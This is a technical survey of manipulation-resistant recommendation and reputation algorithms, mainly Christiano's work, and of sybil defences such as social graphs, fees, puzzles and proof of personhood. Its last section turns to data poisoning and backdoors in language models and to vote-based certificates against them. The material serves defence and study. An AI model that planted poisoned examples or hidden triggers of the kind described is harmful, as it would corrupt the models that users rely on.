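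The limit applies unless the number of users is astronomically large. A site with enough users could give each possible policy its own group of testers, but 20 contexts and 100 actions allow 10⁴⁰ policies.

In simulations with 20% manipulators, ten contexts, ten actions and 30 interactions per user, the method of Kwon and colleagues did better than either pooling all users' data or having each user learn alone. They also tested an algorithm designed to tolerate a limited amount of corrupted data without knowing who sent it. A small fraction of manipulators defeated this algorithm, because the amount of corrupted data grows for as long as they keep reporting. Kwon and colleagues' method does better because it tracks which account sent each report, as Christiano's does.

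Like Christiano's algorithm, theirs never classifies anyone as honest or malicious. But it recommends one policy to everybody, so it needs an honest majority with similar tastes. It also guarantees a good policy only at the end, without limiting what each user loses along the way. They left open how to do that equally well for all users.

### Learners that exchange advice directly

Other researchers have studied networks of agents that each face their own bandit problem and exchange messages, with no central marketplace. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* has agents exchange tips about which action is best. It found that one malicious agent could eliminate the guaranteed benefit of earlier methods. In the same year, Dubey and Pentland designed cooperative algorithms that tolerate arbitrary behaviour by some agents and protect privacy, so that what an agent shares reveals little about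 any single observation. The agents do not need to know the shape of the network. Like Awerbuch and Kleinberg's work, these papers rely on statistical assumptions about rewards, so their guarantees do not cover a merchant who cheats selectively.

Some of the newest work, including *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) and *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior*, studies agents who are selfish rather than malicious. The latter paper uses penalties to discourage free-riding. In its experiments, a free-riding agent had lower regret but incurred a significantly higher penalty. This line of work addresses a gap in Christiano's model, where honest users report faithfully whether or not it benefits them.

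Cheng (2026), in *Aligning AI System with Human Preference*, considers agents whose choices affect each other's rewards, such as firms deciding how much to produce. In a broad class of such games, an attacker who corrupts one agent's feedback can steer the whole group away from its equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its choice alone. Cheng also finds a built-in trade-off between learning efficiently and resisting this attack. Filtering reports would not be enough in this setting, because a firm that floods the market with goods lowers everyone's prices whether or not the others listen to it. In Christiano's marketplace, by contrast, Max can hurt Hana only through what he reports, and an expert can stop listening to him.

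## How can a system learn which merchants, items or people to trust?

The algorithms in the previous section find one good expert for a group of honest users, which helps a shopper who wants to know which merchant is best. But a shopper who has already found a merchant wants to know whether to trust that merchant, and a marketplace with a thousand merchants has to answer that question for each of them.

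Awerbuch and Kleinberg also work on the first problem. The second is the subject of Christiano's work on reputation. In each round:

1. A user comes across a resource, such as a merchant, a film or a hotel.
2. Nature fixes a loss between −1 and 1 for the encounter. A negative loss is a gain.
3. The learner accepts or rejects on the user's behalf.
4. If it accepts, the user suffers the loss and reports it. If it rejects, the loss is 0 and nobody finds out what would have happened.

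Zero represents the value of what the user would otherwise have done, so a good film counts as a loss if it replaces a great one. Somebody has to estimate that loss before the reports can be interpreted.

The benchmark is the loss the honest users would have had with the best fixed list S of resources, accepting everything on the list and rejecting everything else:

OPT(H) = min over S of Σ ℓₜ, over the rounds where the user is in H and the resource is in S

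Suppose the honest users' total losses, if they always accepted, would be −40 at one merchant, −5 at a second and +30 at a third. The best list contains the first two, so OPT(H) is −45. The list is fixed, even though losses may change over time in any way. If the first merchant's −40 is the sum of −60 from a good year and +20 from a year of cheating, it stays on the list, so a learner can have low regret without detecting the change.

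### Why the earlier methods fall short

One could treat every possible list as an expert. With a thousand merchants there are about 10³⁰¹ lists, far too many to store.

The learner needs to apply what it learns about a user at one merchant to all the others. If it ran a separate copy of the earlier algorithm for each merchant, with "accept" and "reject" as the only options, each copy would have almost no data on who was lying. For example, if 10,000 users make 100 decisions each among 1,000 merchants, the average user meets any given merchant 0.1 times.

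A third idea is to look for the list with the best total payoff over all users. Suppose 100 users each visit merchants A and B once a week. Ninety are honest, and they gain 0.5 at A and lose 0.1 at B. The other ten work for B, and they report a gain of 1 at B and nothing at A. The reported weekly gains are

- accepting only A: 90 × 0.5 = 45
- accepting both: 45 − 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 1 = 46

so the learner accepts both, and the honest users lose 9 a week at B.

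Giving each user their own list would solve this example, but a guarantee about the total would still let manipulators' reported gains offset honest users' real losses. Christiano reports that a learner that competed with a richer set of policies did not protect every set of honest users either.

### Learning changes to a policy

Christiano's solution is to have the learner look for good changes to its current policy. A labelling marks each user and each merchant as "in" or "out", and the learner reads it as a proposal:

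- If the user and the merchant are both in, accept.
- If the user is in and the merchant is out, reject.
- If the user is out, leave the current decision alone.

The last rule protects honest users. The labelling that marks the members of H and their best merchants as "in" changes nothing in the manipulators' rounds, so nothing they report there can make it look better or worse. It changes the total loss only through its effect on H.

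The full version has three labels, −1, 0 and 1. Zero means "out" and the other two both mean "in". The extra label lets the same algorithm protect the second party as well when that party is a person. (The dissertation's third rule contains an index slip. It gives the first party both the label −1 and the label 0, but the 0 belongs to the second party, as the formula for C a few lines later confirms.)

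The learner does not know which labelling is best, so it spreads probability over many of them. For the user and merchant in the current round, let J be the probability that the proposal is to accept, and C the probability that it is to reject. If the learner currently accepts with probability q, the proposals would change this to

J + (1 − J − C) · q

The learner chooses the q that this formula leaves unchanged, which is J/(J + C).

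Suppose Hana, the honest user from the previous section, comes across merchant B, with J = 0.3 and C = 0.1. The learner accepts with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If dealing with B has a loss of 0.8, the possible proposals have these effects:

| Proposal | Probability | Chance of accepting afterwards | Effect on Hana's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.3 | 100% | +0.2 |
| Reject | 0.1 | 0% | −0.6 |
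| Leave alone | 0.6 | 75% | 0 |

The average effect is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6, which is zero. It would be zero for any other loss too, because the average proposal does not move the 75%. But some individual proposals did better than others. Rejecting would have helped, so the learner shifts probability towards labellings that reject B for Hana. If J and C both became 0.2, it would accept B half the time.

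### Why this protects every honest set

The learner updates its probabilities with an online learning algorithm. The algorithm's regret bound guarantees that its proposals do almost as well in total as the best fixed labelling. The learner always chooses the q that these proposals leave unchanged, so they have no effect. No fixed labelling could therefore have improved the total by more than the regret bound.

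This applies to the labelling for H. Following that labelling throughout would have changed H's loss to OPT(H) and left everyone else's loss the same. The total loss would have improved by exactly the regret of H, so the regret of H is at most the regret bound. For example, if the honest users had a total loss of −4,000 and their best list would have given them −5,000, this labelling would have improved the total by 1,000, which is impossible if the regret bound is 600.

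The argument works for any H, so two groups with opposite tastes each get close to their own best list.

Blum and Mansour used a similar fixed point in 2005, for a different kind of regret. Christiano's 2014 protocol started by accepting everyone, and after each round it moved every pair's probability only part of the way towards the balance point. Christiano found that the hardest step of the proof was showing that these probabilities change slowly. The dissertation's algorithm sets each probability directly to J/(J + C), which makes the proof much shorter.

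### A stand-in for too many labellings

If each of a hundred users and merchants can have one of three labels, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Finding the best one is NP-hard even in hindsight, so no known method is fast in every case.

The learner can avoid this search because each round involves only one pair. Christiano (2014), in *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming*, calls such problems local. Someone predicting which of two teams will win needs only a probability for that match, not a complete ranking of the league. The learner can therefore keep a table with the probability of each combination of labels for each pair. For a hundred users and merchants, the table is 300 by 300, or 90,000 entries.

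The entries must also be consistent with one another. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each belong to one of two teams. A table could list Ann and Ben as always on different teams, and do the same for Ben and Carl and for Ann and Carl. Any one of these entries could be true, but all three cannot. If the learner allowed such tables, it would in effect treat every pair as a separate problem, learning nothing about one pair from evidence about another, and its regret would be of order √(N²T) instead of √(NT).

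To fix this, Christiano requires the table to be **positive semidefinite**, meaning that its entries could be the average products of some set of random quantities. If +1 stands for one team and −1 for the other, the claims about the teams make the average product for each pair −1. The average square of the sum of all three numbers would then be 3 + 6 × (−1) = −3. A square is never negative, so the condition excludes this table.

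It allows some impossible tables. For example, it allows each of the three pairs to be on different teams 75% of the time, while real assignments cannot achieve more than 67% for all three at once. The learner therefore competes with some policies that no labelling could produce. This does no harm, because doing nearly as well as the best policy in a larger set also means doing nearly as well as the best labelling. Allowing these extra tables lets a computer find the best table in a reasonable time with a standard method called semidefinite programming.

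The learner also needs a **regulariser**, a term that prevents it from reacting too strongly to a few reports. In multiplicative weights, the regulariser is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Rewarding entropy discourages the learner from settling on a few options too early. But some of the allowed tables do not correspond to any real set of probabilities, so they have no entropy in the usual sense.

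They do always correspond to a set of bell-curve random quantities, and the entropy of those depends on the logarithm of the table's determinant. The determinant is a single number that is large when the quantities vary freely and near zero when some of them almost determine the others. For two quantities with correlation c it is 1 − c², which falls from 1 when they are unrelated to 0.19 when the correlation is 0.9. In each round, the learner picks the table that best combines a low loss on past reports with a high log-determinant. (It first adds a constant along the table's diagonal, which keeps the logarithm finite.)

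An earlier method by Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz used a different regulariser and had a regret of order √(N log N · T). The log-determinant regulariser removes the log N factor, which Christiano points out could mean that users needn't wait longer for good recommendations as a site grows. Liu, Moridomi and colleagues later extended the regulariser to use side information, and removed a logarithmic factor from the mistake bound for filling in a table's missing entries (*A generalised log-determinant regularizer for online semi-definite programming and its applications*, 2020).

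With L possible labels, Christiano proved a regret of order √(NL³T) and suspected that the same algorithm achieves √(NLT). Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning*. They also showed that a fast algorithm with a substantially better dependence on L would solve the planted clique problem, which is to detect whether someone has hidden a group of mutual acquaintances in a random network. Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm can solve this problem when the group is small. A learner with unlimited computing time could reach √(N log L · T). The gap between this bound and √(NLT) hardly matters for accepting and rejecting, which needs only three labels, but it would matter for a system that gave each merchant one of a hundred grades, where √L is 10 and √(log L) is about 2.

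### How quickly regret falls

The learner sees a loss only when it accepts, so it must sometimes accept an offer that looks bad. Christiano's algorithm accepts every offer with a probability of at least η. Theorem 18 of the dissertation then leads to a bound made up of three costs:

- Accepting bad offers to test them costs at most about ηT.
- The learner scales up the losses it sees, as in the bandit problem, here by a factor of up to 1/η. With a learning rate of η², the resulting noise costs about another ηT.
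- Learning the labels of N users and merchants from scratch costs about N/η².

The regret of H is therefore at most of order

ηT + N/η²

The two terms are equal when η³ = N/T, so the best η is (N/T)^(1/3) up to a constant factor, and the regret is of order N^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With k = T/N decisions per user, the regret per user is of order k^(2/3).

Theorem 19 gives a lower bound of order √(NT), or √k each. Its proof has one user who visits N merchants in turn, and every visit is a coin toss between a loss of 1 and a gain of 1. Take 100 merchants and 100 visits to each. Whatever the learner does, its expected loss is zero. In hindsight, though, about half of the merchants will have been lucky for this user, and a list of just those merchants would have gained about 400 over the 10,000 visits. Nobody lies in this example, so part of the regret is the price of learning from noisy results. (The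 theorem's inequality has its sides the wrong way round. As printed, it would mean that users do better than the benchmark.)

This table compares the two bounds, with constants dropped:

| Decisions per user | Proved regret per user | Lower bound per user | Minimum chance of accepting any offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 100 | 22 | 10 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 464 | 100 | 4.6% |

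According to the last column, a marketplace that designed for 1,000 decisions per user would still have to let through one in ten offers from merchants it had strong reason to think were dishonest. Christiano suggests that a version of the table-learning algorithm built for partial feedback could improve this rate, but did not have an efficient one.

The table gives regret per user as the total divided by the number of all users. Honest users bear all of the regret, so if they are a tenth of the population, the bound for each is ten times higher. At 1,000 decisions, that bound would be 1,000, which is too high to guarantee anything. When nearly everyone is honest, the bound is still higher than it should be because it depends on the total number of users, N. The expert-advice algorithm's best bound depends mainly on the number of manipulators, and Christiano left open whether the reputation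 bound could do the same.

N here also includes the merchants, which makes little difference on a site with many more users than merchants. But on a site with 10,000 users and a million products, the bound for 1,000 decisions rises from about 100 to about 470 per user, because most products have too few buyers to establish a reputation.

The 2014 version of the reputation paper proves the same N^(1/3) · T^(2/3) rate. The abstract of Christiano's 2016 conference version describes the protocol as reaching optimal behaviour "after a constant number of interactions per user". At this rate, "constant" means that the number doesn't depend on how many users there are, though it can still be large. Reducing the regret to 0.1 per decision takes about 1,000 decisions per user, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about a million.

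### When people trade with each other

So far only one party to each deal has had anything at stake. The 2014 paper also covers deals in which both parties do, and their payoffs may differ. Its example is a community whose members can do each other favours. In each round Alice can help Bob at a loss of 1 to herself, and Bob gains more than 1 on average but sometimes gains nothing. If Bob reports no benefit, the others cannot tell whether the favour failed by chance, Alice only pretended to help, or Bob is lying.

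No protocol can protect every group if the favours all go one way. If only Alice gets the chance to help Bob, the group {Alice, Bob} does best when she always helps, but the group {Alice} does best when she never does. Christiano therefore assumes either that users can pay each other or that, before each deal, both parties expect to gain equally.

Payments can solve this by evening out the two parties' payoffs. If Alice loses 1 and Bob gains 3, Bob pays Alice 2 and each ends up with a gain of 1. The learner can then treat the deal as having a single payoff. If the two parties' reports disagree, the learner records the worst possible payoff. Two honest users always agree, so this affects only deals that involve a liar.

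Christiano's protocol uses points instead of real money. Simple versions, which exchanged each favour for a fixed number of points, failed because honest users could run out of points and have to stop trading. Manipulators could cause this deliberately by doing many favours and hoarding the points they earned.

In the version that works, the price depends on what both parties have. Everyone starts with a balance of 1, and the protocol equalises each party's payoff plus a multiple of the change in the logarithm of their balance. The logarithm falls without limit as a balance approaches zero, so nobody ever runs out. The learner then counts a deal as the average of the two payoffs, weighted by the balances. When Alice and Bob both have a balance of 1, the deal above counts as

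(1 × (−1) + 1 × 3) / 2 = +1

If Bob has taken many favours without returning them and is down to 0.1, the same deal counts as

(1 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3) / 1.1 ≈ −0.64

The learner now has a reason to stop such deals, although nobody has accused Bob of anything. Bob can recover by helping others.

The regret again grows as k^(2/3), multiplied by the largest possible payoff. Suppose half of the users are honest, and a favour uses up 1 unit of value and produces either 0 or 3, with equal chance. If the honest users had known who was honest, each would have gained about 0.25k from k interactions. The bound on their loss from not knowing is about 6k^(2/3), so the guaranteed gain becomes positive only after about 14,000 interactions per user. If the regret grew as √k, it would take about 600. These figures ignore constants, but they roughly match Christiano's estimates, given earlier.

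The dependence on the largest payoff is also wasteful when a single event is strong evidence that a user is dishonest. Christiano gives the example of a dishonest user who physically attacks someone. No honest user would do that, so one report should be nearly enough to identify the attacker, but the bound counts the attack like any other bad result.

### The cost of computing it

The learner has to solve a new semidefinite program in every round, and the time this takes grows faster than the square of the number of users. For 10,000 users and merchants, the table has 900 million entries. For a million, it has nine trillion. If each of a million users made 1,000 decisions, the site would have to solve about a billion such programs.

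Christiano calls the 2014 protocol "hopelessly undistributed" because every participant has to track everyone else or trust a central party that does. One possible remedy is replacing the semidefinite program with random walks over the network of past dealings. EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, already works this way and is much faster, but manipulators can exploit it. Christiano hoped that a different online learning algorithm could combine EigenTrust's speed with the protocol's guarantee, and in 2017 he still listed a fast, distributed version as an open problem.

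## Does it help to know who is connected to whom, or to make accounts costly?

Every guarantee so far weakens as manipulators open more accounts. In Christiano's expert-advice bound, √(T(n + log M)), each account outside the honest set adds 1 to n, and Resnick and Sami proved that no useful recommender can withstand unlimited fake accounts, in their sense. When accounts are easy to open, a system can respond by using something a new account lacks, such as friends, or by making each account cost something.

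### Learning from friendships

Suppose the operator has a graph of who knows whom, in which every user has d links. Christiano defines α_E(H) as the share of all links that join a member of H to somebody outside it. (The dissertation's introduction counts only honest users' links instead. The two versions roughly agree when half of the users are honest.)

The plain filter treats each user separately, so an expert that has stopped advising nine members of a ring knows nothing about the tenth. The graph version gives each expert a table like the one for merchants in the previous section, with the labels "advise" and "don't advise", and rewards it for giving friends the same label. Its regulariser is

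R_E(X) = −log det(LX + I) − (L/d) · Tr(A_E X)

Here X is the table, L is the number of labels (two), I is the identity matrix and A_E records the links. The first term is again the log-determinant, which favours undecided tables. In the new term, Tr(A_E X) is the sum over all links of the probability that the two friends have the same label, counting each link once in each direction.

The cost of learning a labelling is the gap between its value of R_E and the lowest value any table can reach. The correct labelling of H gives friends the same label on a share 1 − α_E(H) of the links, so its value is at most −LN(1 − α_E(H)). No table can get far below −LN, because a table cannot be very undecided and also make nearly all friends agree. Christiano proves that the lowest value is at least −LN(1 + O((log d)/d)). The gap is therefore of order N(α_E(H) + (log d)/d), which replaces n in the bound:

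√(T · (N·(α_E(H) + (log d)/d) + log M))

Suppose a network has 10,000 users with 200 links each. Half the users are manipulators, and 1% of the million links join manipulators to honest users, so the average honest user has two manipulators among 200 friends. The crossing links contribute 100 to the bound and the (log d)/d term contributes about 265, for a total of 365, compared with 5,000 without the graph. With only 100 manipulators, using the graph makes the bound worse, because the 265 alone is more than 100.

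This table gives the regret bound for each honest user after a single decision, with 100 experts and constants dropped:

| Manipulators | α_E(H) | n | Graph term replacing n | Bound without graph | Bound with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 365 | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 1,265 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.02% | 100 | 267 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2% | 100 | 465 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

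Nobody can lose more than 1 on one decision, so a bound of 1.4 guarantees nothing. The first row supports Christiano's claim that the graph bound is meaningful from the first decision, but the claim depends on the constants. The proof multiplies (log d)/d by 16, and including that factor alone raises the 0.38 to 1.3. The dissertation's introduction summarises the bound as √(k·α_E(H)) per user, which leaves out (log d)/d, the larger of the two parts in the first row.

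Some of this may be slack in the proof. Christiano knows of no statistical reason why the (log d)/d term could not be reduced to 1/d, which would contribute 50 here instead of 265. The term cannot be smaller than 1/d, because if the users form separate groups of d friends and only one member of each group ever buys anything, the links reveal nothing about the buyers.

The graph version also uses far more memory, because it needs a separate table for every expert. In this example the tables hold about 40 billion entries, compared with a million numbers for the plain filter. The graph version does not yet work when users report only on what they tried, because its filter has the weaker of the two guarantees described earlier. It does work for the reputation problem if the graph includes the merchants. With the first row's figures, it would cut that regret bound to about a third.

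### Do manipulators have few honest friends?

Christiano expects α_E(H) to be "radically smaller" than the share of manipulators among all users, and compares the share of malicious people on the internet with the share among one's Facebook friends. This sounds plausible, but the graph helps only if manipulators use most of their links on each other. If each of N users has d links and n of the users are manipulators, at most nd of the Nd/2 links can connect a manipulator to an honest user. So N·α_E(H) is at most 2n, and it reaches 2n when manipulators befriend only honest users.

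*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 668,000 accounts that the Chinese social network Renren had banned as fakes, and found that about 80% had no link to any other fake. The largest connected cluster contained 63,541 fakes, which had about 135,000 links to one another and 9.85 million to honest users. The links between fakes seem to have been accidental. Attackers used software, one version of which cost $37, to find popular users and send them friend requests, and some of those popular users were other fakes.

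People accepted only 26% of the fakes' friend requests, compared with 79% of requests from normal users. But about 70% of the fakes that Yang and colleagues examined closely sent at least 40 requests an hour, enough to gain about ten new friends at that acceptance rate.

Renren had 120 million users, so the fakes were under 1% of accounts and α_E(H) was probably small, but so was the plain count of fakes. With 200 links per user, the (log d)/d term alone would contribute about 3.2 million accounts, nearly five times the number of fakes found. Renren could have missed a tight ring of fakes. Still, the attackers it caught had collected millions of honest friends, even though no defence had given them a particular reason to.

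Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu (2016), in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, conclude from such evidence that limiting the number of links between fakes and honest users is too strong an assumption. They assume instead that a random fraction of honest users are gullible and will befriend anybody, while the rest refuse fakes. This weaker assumption does not solve the problem for the graph bound. The bound holds for every group, so one could leave the gullible users out of H, but their links to careful users would then count as crossing. If a tenth of the 5,000 honest users in the example were gullible, these links could add as much as nine percentage points to α_E(H).

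Newer evidence on automated accounts is thin. In an experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70% of the participants who could follow a language-model bot did so at least once, and 54% of those followed it in all three rounds. Suspecting that it was artificial did not seem to deter them. But this bot gave accurate information, so people had a good reason to follow it. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes bots that choose whom to follow and vary how they interact until their network resembles a human one. This was a simulation, so it cannot show how many real people would accept the bots as friends.

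A designer could use a graph of closer relationships. Haifeng Yu, DSybil's lead author, argues in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011) that links on sites like Facebook carry too little trust, and suggests inferring trust from signs such as video calls or regular private conversations. Such links would be harder for manipulators to get, but honest users would also have fewer of them. With 20 links per user instead of 200, (log d)/d contributes about 1,500 in the example, which is still much better than 5,000. The smaller graph beats the larger one only if more than about 12% of the larger graph's links cross.

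### Why this is different from finding fakes in the graph

Most research on sybils and social networks uses the graph to decide which accounts are fake. Yu explains the idea with SybilLimit, a method that lets one honest user judge other accounts:

1. The user takes many random walks through the network, moving from friend to friend.
2. The account being judged does the same.
3. If a walk from each side ends on the same link, the user accepts the account as honest.

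If few links join fake accounts to honest users, most random walks that start among honest users stay there. With a million honest users, 1,000 links to fakes and walks of 20 steps, the average chance of crossing to the fakes is at most 2%. In experiments on networks of 100,000 to a million users, SybilLimit accepted about 95% of honest users, along with ten to twenty fakes for each such link. This limit would have been useless on Renren, where ten fakes for each of 9.85 million links comes to about 98 million accounts.

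SybilLimit also assumes that honest users are so well connected that short walks reach all parts of their network. Researchers disagree whether this is true. According to Yu, studies that support it usually remove people with few friends first, and removing everyone with fewer than five can shrink some networks by more than half. In SybilLimit's design, people with few friends can still judge others, but nobody else will count their votes.

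Christiano's algorithm needs no such assumption, and it does not accept or reject users. The graph only affects how readily an expert applies what it has learned about one user to that user's friends. A newcomer with no friends still gets recommendations. A fake account loses influence as its false reports accumulate, even if it has a thousand honest friends. If the graph is misleading, the bound rises to order N, as if the learner had to learn about every user separately. A misleading graph can harm SybilLimit more, because accepted fakes keep their votes whatever they report.

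Schoenebeck and colleagues propose a cautious way to detect fake accounts, based on the assumption that people with similar locations, incomes or interests tend to know one another. A real person's friends would then mostly cluster together, while the friends of a fake that befriends gullible people at random would not. Their method produces a list of well-connected users that should contain no fakes, but it leaves out honest people on the edges of the network, because the graph alone does not seem to be enough to tell them from fakes.

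The graph of accepted friendships also omits some of the best evidence, such as how often an account sends requests and how often people refuse them. Yang and colleagues built a detector from these two signals and whether an account's friends knew each other. With simple thresholds, it caught 98.7% of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 normal users. It led Renren to ban about 100,000 accounts within six months. Attackers can respond by changing their behaviour, for instance by sending fewer requests and choosing their targets better.

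### Charging for an account

If the operator cannot tell which accounts are fake, it can charge for every account. Christiano suggests charging an entry fee and redistributing the money so that additional manipulators do not harm honest users on balance, but leaves open how to do this.

Redistributing the money is the hard part, because sharing it equally among all accounts would also refund the manipulators. Suppose each newcomer's fee went to existing users instead. With 100 manipulators among 10,000 users who each make ten decisions, one more manipulator raises the honest users' total regret bound by about 15. If the worst possible purchase wastes $20, compensating them would take a fee of about $300, which few honest shoppers would pay. The true damage may be far below the bound, so a smaller fee might be enough. But if one attacker already owned half of the accounts, half of every new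 fee would go back to that attacker.

Computational puzzles make users spend computing time instead of money. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the usual argument against them. Honest users must spend some fixed fraction of the computing time the attacker spends, every time, while the attacker needs to win only once. Before long, the honest users' computing has cost more than the thing they are protecting is worth.

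*Peace Through Superior Puzzling* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) showed that honest users can use much less computing than the attacker. If the attacker uses A units of computing per second and J honest users join per second, the paper's algorithm requires honest users to use on the order of √(AJ) + J units per second. With one honest arrival per second and an attacker who uses 10,000 units per second, honest users need about 100, ignoring constants. The paper also proved that no algorithm in a large family can do substantially better.

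Their later algorithm, Ergo, works even when membership changes quickly. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, set the price of joining as follows:

1. Estimate how long it normally takes for one honest user to join.
2. Charge each newcomer 1 unit, plus 1 for every account that joined within that time.
3. When arrivals and departures together exceed one eleventh of the membership, make every member solve a 1-unit puzzle at the same moment, and remove those who fail.

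If an attacker adds 100 accounts in the time it takes one honest user to arrive, the cost per account rises from 1 unit for the first to 100 for the last, for a total of 5,050. The next honest user then pays 101, compared with about 1 in a quiet period.

Ergo keeps fakes below a sixth of all accounts if the attacker controls at most an eighteenth of the total computing power. For Christiano's bound, this would cap n at about 1,670 out of 10,000. The limit on computing power is hard to guarantee on a consumer website. Yu notes that a determined attacker can easily have far more computing power than an honest user with an old PC. The third step also requires all members to be online together, which is reasonable for a network of computers but not for a shop whose customers visit twice a year.

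Puzzles that take human effort have become a weak barrier. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs, tests for telling humans from software, for as little as a dollar per thousand. One program now passes every challenge in a widely used version in no more attempts than a person needs.

### Limiting each person to one account

Proof of personhood ties each account to a different person, so an attacker needs more people to get more accounts. The best-known deployment is World, which scans people's irises with a device called an Orb and says it has verified about 18 million people. In October 2026, it launched tools for banks and AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). People can now download its app in more than 150 countries, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes,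 *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

European Union rules require every member state to provide a free digital identity wallet, holding identity data that must be unique to one person within that state. Porcelli proposes using the wallet without identifying visitors to websites. The wallet shows the identity data to one registered issuer, which supplies a limited number of tokens, signed so that the issuer can't recognise them later. The browser spends a token at each site, which reveals only that some person vouches for the visitor. The limit per person is not yet secure, because it depends on wallets allowing each person only one pseudonym with the issuer.

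This kind of privacy conflicts with manipulation-resistant learning. Christiano's learner has to recognise a user from one decision to the next, but Porcelli's tokens are designed to make two visits by the same person impossible to link. A marketplace could ask for a token only when someone opens an account, and keep a record for that account. But the supply of tokens is renewed periodically, so a patient attacker could open more accounts each time. A permanent pseudonym for each site would fit the algorithm better. Porcelli describes a scheme, SyRA, that gives each person one pseudonym per context, and pseudonyms from different contexts cannot be linked. SyRA requires a credential that already identifies a unique person.

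Simpler systems can expose a lot about their users. If someone shows the same credential directly to several sites, the sites can link that person's visits. Porcelli cites a study that found that, in US states that require age checks, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify age. The company often collects face photos, government identity documents and the name of the site a person wants to visit.

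Even a perfect personhood check cannot stop people from renting out their identities. In Idena, a system that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, some participants rented their keys to "puppeteers". The paid reviewers whom Singapore's regulator described would pass any test of personhood, because they are real people. With personhood checks, an attacker therefore has to pay for willing people instead of fake accounts. This could be a large improvement where accounts are otherwise free, but n would still include everyone the attacker can afford to hire.

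AI agents make the counting harder. Porcelli's design deliberately lets a program use its owner's tokens, so a site cannot tell a shopper's own assistant from a bot using a rented identity. If agents have their own accounts, a limit on people does not limit the agents, since one operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests that operators might vouch for their agents or put down deposits, but it finds no current standard guaranteeing that two agents are independent.

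## Do comparable guarantees exist for large trained models?

In Christiano's problems, the attacker controls users. Each report comes from an account, so the learner can track how that account has behaved and give Hana and Max different recommendations. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns mostly from a large collection of web pages that engineers gather before anyone uses it, so the attacker controls training examples instead of users. A web page seldom comes with a reliable identity, nobody reports a loss after the model has learned from it, and all users get the same model.

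The earlier example of the 60 and the 40 users therefore applies in full. A system that gives everyone the same answer cannot be right in both cases, so a guarantee for training data must either assume a limit on the number of false examples or cover something weaker than a single correct answer.

Data poisoning means planting false examples in a model's training data. Outlier filters try to find these examples. A certificate is a proof that leaving them in the data does not change a particular output, as long as there are no more than a stated number of them.

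### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a certificate from a simple procedure:

1. Compute a number from each example's own content, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part, always in the same order and with the same random seed.
3. Let every classifier vote on each new input, and output the label with the most votes.

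The assignment depends only on the example itself, so a false example cannot move other examples into different parts. Because the order and seed are fixed, a part with unchanged data always produces the same classifier.

The certificate comes from counting votes. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Moving that vote from the leading label to the runner-up shrinks the lead by 2, so a lead of 101 votes survives 50 additions or removals. Altering an example can change two parts, because the new version may be assigned to a different part from the old one. Each alteration can therefore shrink the lead by 4, and the same lead survives only 25. If the attacker can change only labels, and the assignment ignores labels, each alteration changes only one part and the lead survives 50.

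The proof works for any classifier, including deep neural networks, and for any false examples. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. It covers them only if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The table's last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified label.

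| Images | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one classifier | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| Photos in ten classes | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| Photos in ten classes | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
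| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger lead in the vote, but it leaves each classifier with less to learn from. With 3,000 parts, each digit classifier trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, though the vote is still right on 93% of digits. Photos are harder to classify, and increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 lowered accuracy and weakened the certificate.

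### Why the certificate is small on web-scale data

A unanimous vote has a lead of k, the number of parts, so the certificate can't exceed k/2. As a share of the data, this limit is one divided by twice the size of a part. For photos split into parts of 1,000, the limit is one example in 2,000, and the actual result was about one in 5,600.

A language model needs far more data than a digit classifier. Suppose a useful one needs at least ten million pages. A billion pages would then make at most 100 parts, and the certificate could cover at most 50 false pages, or one in twenty million. If the model needs the whole collection, there is only one part and no certificate.

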